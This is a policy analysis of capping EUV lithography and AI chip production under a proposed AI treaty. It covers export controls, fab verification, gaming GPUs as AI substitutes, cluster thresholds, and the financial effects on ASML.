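The November change was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting AI chips made abroad, but it has also affected phone chips. TSMC used to check the computing power and other technical features of certain Chinese designs to decide whether they needed a licence. It can no longer do this for affected customers, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer has an American licence. These customers can now generally use only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

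Samsung has also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that companies could previously avoid the licence requirement by proving that a chip was not for AI. One industry source thought the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delay could seriously disrupt production. Nobody has confirmed how many chips are affected. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk because the rule covers nodes up to about ten years old.

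Those older nodes don't use EUV, so an EUV cap wouldn't affect their chips. But a cap with an exemption could hurt phone makers in the same way. If governments didn't trust a fab's or designer's classification, they would probably hold up the chips until somebody had examined them. If a three-month delay made a phone maker miss the holiday season, the company would lose much of what the exemption was supposed to protect.

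A list of approved designers wouldn't solve this. The Straits Times reports that the American list includes Apple and the phone-chip designer MediaTek, but also Nvidia and AMD. The list separates companies the US government trusts from those it doesn't, which serves the purpose of an export control. But a cap on AI chips would have to count Nvidia's accelerators even if the government trusted Nvidia. Only the technical checks are useful for that count, and the bureau has stopped accepting them for designers it distrusts.

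The two years of the rule offer some encouragement, because TSMC and its packagers applied a test based on what a chip contained without halting production. But they applied it to only a minority of their customers, and a customer who had to wait lost only time. Under an EUV cap, the same test could determine whether an AI company got another gigawatt of chips that year.

### Checking the fab's own records

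A fab that wanted to exceed its AI limit would find it hard to hide exposures. ASML already seems to receive counts from its customers' scanners, since its staff have published totals. If ASML or an inspection agency reported each scanner's total, the fab's entries for all products, repeats and tests would have to add up to that number. The fab could still assign exposures to the wrong class.

Governments would have to decide whether ASML could share those counts, and China might not trust a company that depends on American technology. An independent instrument on each of the few hundred scanners would reduce that problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

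The leading chipmakers make most of their own EUV masks, so they have no outside mask maker to vouch for a design. But two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all of the blank plates, so inspectors could compare the number of blanks a fab bought with the masks it registered, scrapped or still had in stock. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests also comparing a fab's purchases of wafers and chemicals with its declared production.

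A fab could send inspectors a short code computed from each day's log. If anyone later edited an entry, the log would no longer match the code. The code wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start, so inspectors would still have to choose some boxes at random and compare the pattern on the wafers with the registered design.

The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no public evidence that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards. The agency did much worse with undeclared facilities. It investigated such sites in four countries, and in three of them it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

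Undeclared machines are a much smaller worry with EUV than in nuclear inspections, because ASML keeps track of every scanner. The harder problem is telling what a chip will be used for, which nuclear inspectors don't really face. They can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but no instrument can show whether a server processor will be used for AI.

### What fabs would have to reveal

Even simple totals could be sensitive. Anyone who knew the number of exposures for an iPhone processor could estimate how many wafers Apple had ordered, months before the phone went on sale. If they also knew the number of working chips, they could work out TSMC's yield, which Samsung and Intel would like to know.

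Other governments don't need most of this. They could receive two totals per fab each quarter, one for AI chips and one for everything else, while a small team of inspectors checked the detailed entries on site. TSMC would have to trust the inspectors, but it wouldn't have to give anyone its process recipes, since the count depends only on masks and wafers.

Classification requires more disclosure than counting, because someone has to look at the layouts, and designers would probably resist it more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses a similar problem at AI companies by letting inspectors review training code and data but not take data or storage devices away. It also lets data centres with sensitive work have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Fabs could adopt both rules.

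Companies already tell governments something about how they divide up foundry capacity. Under a January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026), a company that wants a licence to export certain advanced chips must certify, with supporting data, that the exports won't divert foundry capacity from American customers. These declarations cover much less than a product-by-product ledger of EUV use would, and they go to one government that the companies have long dealt with. A rival government would want more evidence than a company's own certification.

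Many of the inspections would have to take place in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point to an arrangement that already works for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could let a neutral agency examine TSMC's masks and logs. China would then have to accept that agency's totals, because Taiwan would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into Fab 18.

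## Gaming GPUs and other consumer chips that can run AI

Even if a ledger recorded every EUV exposure correctly, someone would still have to decide which chips count as AI chips. Gaming graphics cards are the hardest case. The graphics processor (GPU) on a modern card has circuits for multiplying matrices, like those in an AI accelerator, which games use to sharpen images. The designer can truthfully declare the chip a gaming product, and the buyer can then put it in an AI server.

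AI companies could buy gaming cards in place of accelerators if governments exempted the cards from a cap. But if governments counted them as AI chips, gamers would have to share the AI allowance with AI companies.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

The table compares a top gaming card, a desktop processor with an unusually large memory, and two data-centre accelerators. The figures are rounded from the makers' specifications. Arithmetic speed is for 16-bit numbers, and link speeds are the total for both directions.

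| | Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | Apple M3 Ultra (desktop) | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion operations a second | 419 | 29 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | up to 512 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 819 | 3,350 | 22,000 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 128 | 20 per cable | 900 | 3,600 |

For running a model, memory matters most. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit, and the chip reads the ones it is using from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. For a single user, this sets a limit on speed:

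tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read for each token

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Running it, an RTX 5090 could generate at most 112 tokens a second, an M3 Ultra 51 and an H100 209, all faster than most people read. Data centres serve many users at once, and each time a chip reads the parameters from memory it can use them for all those users, so data centres use much more of each accelerator's computing capacity.

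Training a model takes more computation, memory and communication between chips than running it. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so a 32 GB card can train a model of about 2 billion parameters, although it can run one more than 20 times as large. Training a bigger model requires spreading it over several chips, so the speed of the links between them matters. If the chips exchange 2 bytes per parameter after each training step, they send 20 GB per step for a model with 10 billion parameters. That takes at least 0.04 seconds over an H100's links, 0.3 seconds over an RTX 5090's, and 27 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second.

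### Running and training models on consumer hardware

People already run capable models at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models an RTX 5090 could run matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That December, the engineer Jeff Geerling linked four Apple Mac Studio desktops with M3 Ultra chips and ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Together, the machines had 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost about $40,000.

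Training such models at home would take far more computing power than running them. A laptop with 128 GB of memory can run gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the assumptions they use for H100s (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), a single RTX 5090 would need nearly 400 years to train it.

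Many gaming cards together could do it much faster, if their owners could get around the slow links. One way is to have each machine train alone for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary with the others. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents, and cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 400. The same reduction would cut the 27 minutes above to 4 seconds a step. But the machines had H100s, so the run is stronger evidence that training can work over the internet than that it can work on gaming cards.

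There is some evidence that gaming cards can help train AI too. In 2025 Pluralis Research opened the training of a 7.5-billion-parameter model to volunteers whose cards had at least 16 GB of memory. Prime Intellect's second model, also from 2025, used reinforcement learning. The trials in this method only require running the model, which gaming cards do well. Consumer hardware may become more useful for AI training as reinforcement learning makes up more of it.

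These models are still small. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²². On the assumptions above, 76 RTX 5090s could reach the ban's threshold in a year. If slow links reduced the cards to a tenth of their peak speed, about 380 would be needed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Reaching that level in a year would take 3,800 cards at the reduced speed.

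A few hundred volunteers with gaming cards could break the treaty's limit, though they would struggle to keep up with the leading labs. One of the treaty's measures against this is a restriction on research into distributed training.

### How American export rules treat gaming cards

The US government has had to distinguish gaming chips from AI chips since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first restricted sales of AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had fast arithmetic but lacked fast links, so Nvidia could sell it in China. Nvidia also made versions of its accelerators with slower links to stay under the limit.

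A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test. The bureau dropped the condition on links and relied on two other measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillion operations a second × bits in each number

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

An RTX 5090 has a TPP of 419 × 16, or about 6,700. The density test stops a designer from getting around the TPP limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones.

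The density test alone would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, because small modern chips are dense. The 2023 rule therefore included an exemption for consumer chips. It also added a licence exception for exporters that notify the government. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes both provisions, and the table shows how they fitted together in the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025.

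| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Controlled | Controlled, but the notification exception may apply |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 and density of 5.92 or more | Controlled | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Controlled for fewer countries | Exempt |
| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Controlled for fewer countries | Exempt |

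Nvidia's RTX 5080, for example, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a die of 378 square millimetres, which gives a density of 9.5. It doesn't need a licence as a gaming card, but it would fall in the second row and need one if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

The RTX 4090 and 5090 are above 4,800, so Nvidia designed slower versions for China:

| Card | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
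| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,700 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 |

The slower versions come within about 2% of the limit. The first RTX 5090D could do 29% less arithmetic per second than the RTX 5090 but had the same memory and bandwidth, so it was probably almost as good for running a model for one user. Nvidia reduced the memory and bandwidth in the V2, after the US government had begun to restrict chips by memory bandwidth too.

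Under a newer policy on accelerators, which also includes a bandwidth limit, the government has since January 2026 considered some sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Both limits are more than three times the RTX 5090's figures. They allow chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

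The export rules' method of measuring chips would be useful for a cap, but their test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" would work poorly at a fab. An exporter can apply that test to a finished, marketed card, but a fab has only the die. Nvidia uses the same die in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a server card with three times the memory. AMD's shared chiplets pose the same problem.

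### Gaming cards in AI servers

Nvidia has long tried to keep the gaming and data-centre markets apart. The licence for its gaming-card software forbids most use in data centres, and its gaming cards no longer have the fast links that connect its AI accelerators. Neither measure has stopped people from using the cards for AI.

People in China rebuild gaming GPUs so they can run larger AI models. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. The best-known conversion moves an RTX 4090's processor onto a new board with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and adds a cooler that lets several cards fit side by side in a server. The converted card can run a model twice as large, though it is no faster at arithmetic.

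Smugglers may want gaming cards as well. US prosecutors have accused the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) reports that the case names the RTX 4090 and 5090. The $300 million is the alleged value of the servers, so it gives little indication of how many gaming cards were involved.

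Chinese companies have a growing incentive to use substitutes for AI chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that they are running short of both overseas chips to rent and Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules. The black-market price of a rack of B300s, a recent Nvidia accelerator, has reached $2.8 million. A worldwide cap on AI chips could give companies everywhere the same incentive.

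Efforts to prevent chip diversion have already affected American gamers. In October 2026, the US retailer Micro Center was requiring RTX 5090 buyers to show photo identification, sign a promise not to export the card, and disclose where they would install it (Morales (2026), *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes a customer who faced the same demand when buying a complete PC. The policy follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but the declaration does not appear to be a federal requirement (TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026)).

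Showing identification is a small burden compared with being unable to buy a card. But it's unlikely to stop a determined smuggler, who can lie on the form or pay other people to buy the cards.

### Sixteen H100-equivalents

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents avoids most of these problems because it applies to groups of chips rather than single chips. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. A cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility if it exceeds the limit or has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

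The threshold is partly meant to avoid affecting households. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that a few old game consoles would fall far below the limit. The threshold is also meant to slow illegal training, since 16 H100s running at half of peak speed would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations.

The next table shows how many consumer devices would exceed each part of the threshold.

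| Device | H100-equivalents each | Number to exceed the computing limit | Number to exceed the memory limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 0.12 | 129 | 107 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | 0.23 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 0.33 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 0.42 | 38 | 41 |
| M3 Ultra desktop (512 GB) | 0.03 | about 550 | 3 |

Almost no household has 38 RTX 5090s, which would draw about 22 kilowatts at full power. But a small company or a wealthy hobbyist could afford them. At the card's launch price of $2,000, they would cost $76,000, far less than the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues cite.

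If the treaty counted an Apple desktop's memory as accelerator memory, its memory limit would make Geerling's four machines a covered cluster, even though together they have only an eighth of the computing speed of one H100. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent illegal distributed training, but those desktops would be very slow at it. Adding a minimum computing speed to the rule would exclude them.

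Some businesses would also exceed the threshold without doing any AI work. The draft treats chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections, or work together over a network. An animation studio with 40 RTX 5090 workstations in one building would qualify, and a shop with 40 of the cards in its stockroom would too if the draft is read literally. An exemption for unopened stock would be easy to write, but studios and large gaming cafés would need either regular checks or a higher limit.

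The US government has chosen a much higher limit for a similar purpose. Under its November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 758 H100-equivalents, or 1,790 RTX 5090s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts systems that recommend products or posts because it considers them less of a threat.

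No studio or café would come close to the American threshold. But a company could train a model well above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations with 758 H100-equivalents, so the American threshold would be too high for the treaty's purpose.

### Limiting clusters or limiting production

A limit on clusters can allow powerful gaming cards because a single card can't do much dangerous training on its own. Gamers could keep buying them, and inspectors would only need to find places with dozens of cards or more.

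Those places could be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that it may be quite hard to find fewer than 100 chips. It takes about 24,000 RTX 5090s to match 10,000 H100s, and about 240 to match 100. Someone could hide a few hundred cards in an ordinary office building, and volunteers training together over the internet would not need to keep their cards in one place.

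The draft asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to watch chip sales above one H100-equivalent. If that refers to single chips, no current gaming card is fast enough to count, and someone could buy a thousand without attracting attention. If it refers to the whole order, an order of three RTX 5090s would count. The second reading would catch more bulk buyers but also create more paperwork for PC makers and small studios.

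A production cap, such as the one Article VI would allow, could leave a large gap if it exempted gaming chips, because nobody at the fab can tell whether a die will end up in a home computer or a server.

A gigawatt data centre holds about 350,000 Rubins. Matching their speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take 3.3 million RTX 5090s. Matching their total processing performance (TPP), a measure that takes into account Rubin's speed with numbers that have fewer bits, would take 7.3 million. If each GPU wafer yields 60 usable dies and needs 12 EUV exposures, and each graphics memory wafer needs five, making those cards would take between 0.9 and 1.9 million exposures, compared with about 2 million for the Rubins.

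A shortage of EUV exposures would therefore not stop AI companies from switching to exempt gaming cards, but the companies would have other reasons not to switch. The cards alone would use about 2 to 4 gigawatts, and the slow links between them would make them much worse for training large models. They would be more attractive for running models that fit on one card, and they don't need HBM.

There currently aren't enough gaming cards to replace most AI accelerators. If companies sell 40 million graphics cards a year and the average card has a tenth of an H100's computing power, a year's supply would match only one to three gigawatts of Rubins, compared with roughly 28 gigawatts that AI companies may install in 2026. Exempting gaming cards would create a serious loophole if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of them while a cap limited its production of accelerators.

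Governments could prevent that by exempting a fixed number of gaming cards each year, based on past sales to gamers. AI companies could still buy some of them, probably at prices few gamers would pay, but they couldn't increase the total number. Governments could also count only the fastest cards as AI chips. That would spare most gamers at first, but a fixed threshold would affect more of them over time. Nvidia's top gaming card had a TPP of about 2,300 in 2020 and 6,700 in 2025. If that growth continues, mid-range cards will soon pass 4,800, and governments would have to either raise the threshold or restrict cards that ordinary gamers buy.

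## What a cap would do to ASML and to future machines

A cap on EUV deliveries could cost ASML more than €10 billion a year in sales and still leave it plenty of money for research. It is less clear whether ASML would have reason to spend that money on better machines, which future phones and PCs would also need.

### Where ASML's money comes from

ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Evertiq reports that €3.3 billion of this came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own. ASML expects sales of €44 to €45 billion for all of 2026. ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025.

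EUV machines bring in more than a third of the total. In 2025, ASML earned €11.6 billion from 48 of them, or about €240 million each, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call. In July 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said he expected EUV sales to grow by more than 45% this year (Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). That gives this rough breakdown for 2026:

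| Source of income | Billion euros |
| --- | --- |
| EUV machines | 16.8 |
| Other machines | 15.9 |
| Service and upgrades | 11.8 |
| Total | 44.5 |

The service figure assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third, and the figure for other machines is what remains.

ASML spent €1.3 billion on research in the second quarter, partly because of a reorganisation, and expected to spend about €1.2 billion in the third. At that rate, it will spend about €4.9 billion on research in 2026, or 11% of its sales.

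### What a delivery cap would cost

The next table compares three illustrative cases for 2028 and is not a forecast. The cases start from the roughly 110 standard EUV machines that ASML may make that year. They assume that each machine sells for €240 million and that income from other machines and services stays at its 2026 level. In each case, ASML keeps 56% of its sales after production costs, then spends €4.9 billion on research and €1.4 billion on sales and administration. The table excludes High NA machines.

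| EUV machines delivered in 2028 | EUV sales (€bn) | Total sales (€bn) | Left after production costs (€bn) | Left after research and administration (€bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 30.3 | 24.0 |
| 65 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 24.2 | 17.9 |
| None | 0 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

Holding deliveries at 65 would put ASML's sales €10.8 billion below its plan, but close to this year's. Stopping deliveries would reduce planned sales by €26.4 billion, or nearly half.

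The last row is too optimistic because ASML would still have to pay for factories and staff it no longer fully used. But the remaining business could still cover research and administration unless the share of sales left after production costs fell from 56% to below 23%. ASML could also pay less to shareholders. In the second quarter of 2026, it bought back €1.1 billion of its own shares, almost as much as it spent on research.

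Higher prices and more service income could make up part of the loss. If deliveries were held at 65, a 20% price rise would bring in €3.1 billion, and a 25% rise in service and upgrade income would add another €3 billion. Together they would replace just over half of the lost €10.8 billion. If ASML could deliver no machines at all, service and upgrade income would have to more than triple to make up the loss, which is implausible.

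A freeze on EUV use might hurt ASML more than a freeze on deliveries. By the earlier estimates, chipmakers make about 130 million exposures a year with scanners that could make 150 to 180 million. If use were frozen at that level, they would have little reason to buy more standard machines, except to replace old ones or equip a new fab.

Limiting AI chips instead of scanners would hurt ASML too. At Patel's rates, halving AI's 55 million exposures would free about 47 scanners, nearly three-quarters of the standard machines ASML expects to ship this year. Chipmakers could use the freed scanners for other products before ordering more.

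### Why scarce machines would cost more

ASML sets its prices according to how much its machines are worth to customers. Dassen said in July that current conditions gave ASML "more flexibility for pricing", although long order times would delay the effect. A cap would probably strengthen ASML's bargaining position, since customers have no other supplier and couldn't persuade ASML to build more.

ASML's income already depends on the price of its machines as well as the number it sells. Its EUV revenue rose by 39% in 2025, which Statementdog attributes to more machines and higher prices. The number of machines rose by 9%, so the average price must have gone up by about 27%. Selling more of the faster NXE:3800E model raised the average, as did the four High NA machines ASML sold that year.

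To recover the €10.8 billion from 65 machines, ASML would have to charge about €406 million each, 69% more than now. Customers could probably pay that. At Patel's rates and $1.15 to the euro, the extra €166 million is about four months of TSMC's revenue from the wafers one scanner helps to make. For a memory maker at late-2026 prices, it is less than three weeks of the equivalent revenue. These comparisons overstate the scanner's contribution, because a fab needs a lot of other equipment to earn that revenue, but they suggest that ASML could raise its prices considerably.

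Phone buyers would hardly notice the machine's higher price. Spread over ten years of exposures, €166 million comes to about €28 per exposure, or €560 for a 3-nanometre wafer. With 500 working processors on the wafer, each would cost about €1 more. The shortage of wafers could raise prices far more.

Governments could also take the extra money themselves by auctioning permits to receive scanners. Chipmakers would pay for the permits and have less left to offer ASML.

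### Why suppliers may be more exposed

The German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines and needs to supply only one set per machine. If ASML delivered 65 machines in 2028 instead of 110, Zeiss would sell about 41% fewer sets. ASML could raise its prices to make up for some of the loss, but Zeiss would benefit only if its contract gave it a share of the increase or it could negotiate one.

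Zeiss also couldn't easily switch from making standard EUV optics to making High NA optics. Dassen said that the two require completely different equipment. A cap that led chipmakers to prefer High NA could therefore leave Zeiss with idle equipment for standard optics and too little for High NA.

ASML has a strong interest in keeping Zeiss healthy. In 2016, it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business and to support its work on High NA optics. Smaller suppliers may not get that kind of help. Those selling spare parts would keep some income from existing machines, but a company that mainly supplies parts for new machines could lose much of its business.

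Lost suppliers would make it harder to increase production after a cap ended. ASML has already had a mild version of this problem with its immersion DUV machines. In 2025, it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers later wanted. Deliveries were therefore low in the first half of 2026, though ASML expected to catch up in the second half.

Recovering from a cap of several years would probably take longer, because suppliers might have closed production lines and lost trained staff. ASML says it can reach 110 machines a year in its existing buildings, so floor space wouldn't be the main obstacle. It expects to start building a new campus this year for growth after 2028, but the campus would make little sense under a long cap.

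Even the prospect of a cap could reduce investment. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML has to commit resources before it delivers machines, and that trade restrictions may change in the meantime. If ASML expected a cap that never came, it might build too few machines, and phone makers would face part of the shortage even though AI had not been limited.

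### Whether lower sales would slow research

A new machine costs about the same to develop whether ASML sells 50 or 500, so a smaller market reduces the reward for developing it. Economists have studied this effect most closely in medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug led to 4–6% more new drugs of that type. They based their estimate on changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies couldn't have caused. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Pierre Dubois and colleagues used newer data and methods and found a much smaller increase, about 0.23%.

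In the illustration above, holding deliveries at 65 makes ASML's sales 20% lower than planned. If lithography development responded to sales as drug development did, the smaller estimate would imply about 5% fewer new products and the larger one about 60% fewer. The larger figure is probably far too high for ASML, because a drug company can move its researchers from a shrinking market to a growing one, while ASML has few other products as valuable as its EUV machines.

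A study of French manufacturers provides somewhat closer evidence. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (2018), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that when companies' existing export markets grew for reasons outside their control, the more productive companies filed more patents, though only after a few years. ASML would presumably belong in that group, so a long cap could reduce its research, but the effect might not appear quickly.

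Export controls are a less useful comparison. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to US controls. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank lending fell, which could leave less money for research, but those results don't measure research. The suppliers had also lost customers, whereas under a global cap ASML would have more customers than machines and could charge them more.

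ASML's recent spending suggests that its research budget doesn't closely follow its sales. An analyst on the July call calculated that its operating costs were growing by only about 6% in 2026, compared with 35% for sales. Dassen said that ASML used to hire many more researchers as it grew, but that the present team could support a very ambitious programme. If research spending barely rises when sales grow by a third, it needn't fall much when sales are a fifth below plan. But a complete halt would leave ASML with no new EUV machines to sell, and research on upgrades might be the only research that was still profitable.

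### When chipmakers pay for the research

Chipmakers have paid for ASML's research before. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion over five years to ASML's work on EUV and on machines for larger wafers. That was about €276 million a year, nearly half of ASML's research spending in 2012. The three companies also paid €3.85 billion for shares in ASML, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders.

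At the time, ASML had delivered only a few early EUV machines, and the first devices with EUV-made chips were seven years away. Research on EUV therefore depended on how many machines chipmakers hoped to buy later, rather than on how many ASML was already selling. A permanent cap would limit how many they could hope to buy.

Chipmakers might still help fund ASML's research under a cap, because better machines would be one of the few ways left to make more chips. They could easily afford it. If ASML cut its research spending by a third, replacing the money would cost about €1.6 billion a year, roughly 1% of what DRAM makers earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

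But chipmakers would pay for the research that helped them most. AI accelerators and server memory account for much of their growth, so the money could go to improvements that help AI more than phones. Chipmakers also sometimes choose badly. The larger wafers they helped fund in 2012 never reached production.

### The plans for High NA

The largest chipmakers have made long-term commitments to ASML's newest machines, known as High NA. On 8 September 2026, Samsung said it would start volume production with them in 2028, and TSMC said it would do so in 2030, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). 魏's *High-NA EUV每台要價124億 4大晶片巨頭搶著要 ASML前景光明* (2026) reports that SK Hynix made a commitment too. TSMC had held back because it didn't think the extra productivity justified the price of up to $400 million a machine.

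High NA is still at an early stage. Customers had ten machines running in September, with three more on the way or being installed. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) argues that adoption now depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. Fouquet expects High NA to become cheaper than multiple patterning on standard machines once the new machines are reliable enough.

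ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC also agreed to move from 6-inch to 12-inch masks. With today's masks, High NA machines can print only half of a scanner's usual field at a time. A phone processor fits easily into half a field, but the largest accelerator dies don't, so a fab has to print them as two precisely joined patterns. Larger masks would remove that step. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, says they could also raise the machines' output by 40%. TSMC aims to have a test line for making the masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033.

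A cap that delayed the larger masks would therefore probably hurt AI accelerators more than phones, but one that delayed High NA itself would also affect phones, PCs and memory. ASML expects High NA to be precise enough for up to five future generations of DRAM (IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026)).

A cap could also speed up the move to High NA. If it counted all machines equally, chipmakers would want each one to be the most capable available. An analyst asked in July whether customers who couldn't get standard machines might adopt High NA sooner, and Fouquet said it could become an option as the technology matured. ASML would benefit too, since 65 High NA machines at $400 million each would bring in about €22.6 billion, most of what it could earn from 110 standard ones. Reaching that volume would take years, though, because ASML expects to sell only four or five this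 year and Zeiss would need much more equipment to make High NA optics.

### How faster machines weaken a cap

A cap that counts machines does not limit how many wafers each one can process. Dassen said that 30% more standard machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than this year's machines, because ASML will have sold the last of an older, slower model. The average new machine will therefore add about 12% more capacity than one delivered in 2026. If that improvement continued every year, 65 machines delivered in 2031 would add as much capacity as 112 delivered now.

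High NA machines have even more room to improve. The next table uses ASML's figures for speed and availability, as reported by IT之家. Availability is the share of time a machine is ready to work. The last row assumes that Pieters's 40% comes on top of the other gains.

| High NA machine | Wafers an hour | Availability | Possible exposures a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 | 135 | 84% | 1.0 million |
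| ASML's later target | 180 | 93% | 1.5 million |
| With 12-inch masks | 252 | 93% | 2.1 million |

Fabs will make fewer exposures than this, as they do with standard machines, but the same number of High NA machines could still do about twice as much work by the mid-2030s. Each High NA exposure can also replace two or more on a standard machine.

Upgrades would weaken the cap further. ASML offers them for every version of its EUV machines and plans to develop more in 2027 and 2028 at customers' request. Fouquet said that new machines mostly go to the newest nodes and that many upgrades are for earlier nodes. Upgrades could therefore relieve the shortage at 3 nanometres, provided the rest of the fab could keep up.

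Upgrades would help phone makers and ASML, but they would also let chipmakers print more AI chips. Governments could close this loophole by counting upgrades toward the cap or limiting total wafer capacity, but ASML would then lose income and much of its incentive to make machines faster. It would still have an incentive to make them print finer patterns, which would let chipmakers fit more transistors into each exposure.

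### A loss to every later chip, or part of the purpose

For most people, slower progress in lithography would simply be a loss. Fouquet says ASML designs each new generation of machines to reduce the cost of printing patterns. Without those savings, later phones would have less memory for the same price, and their processors would improve more slowly. A carve-out could reserve wafers for phone makers, but it couldn't make up for better machines that ASML never developed.

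People who want to slow AI may want this delay, because a limit on the number of AI chips becomes weaker as each chip gets more powerful. Krueger, who would get rid of advanced manufacturing techniques altogether, would presumably welcome slower progress, as would anyone who wanted the Chip Production Moratorium to last for decades.

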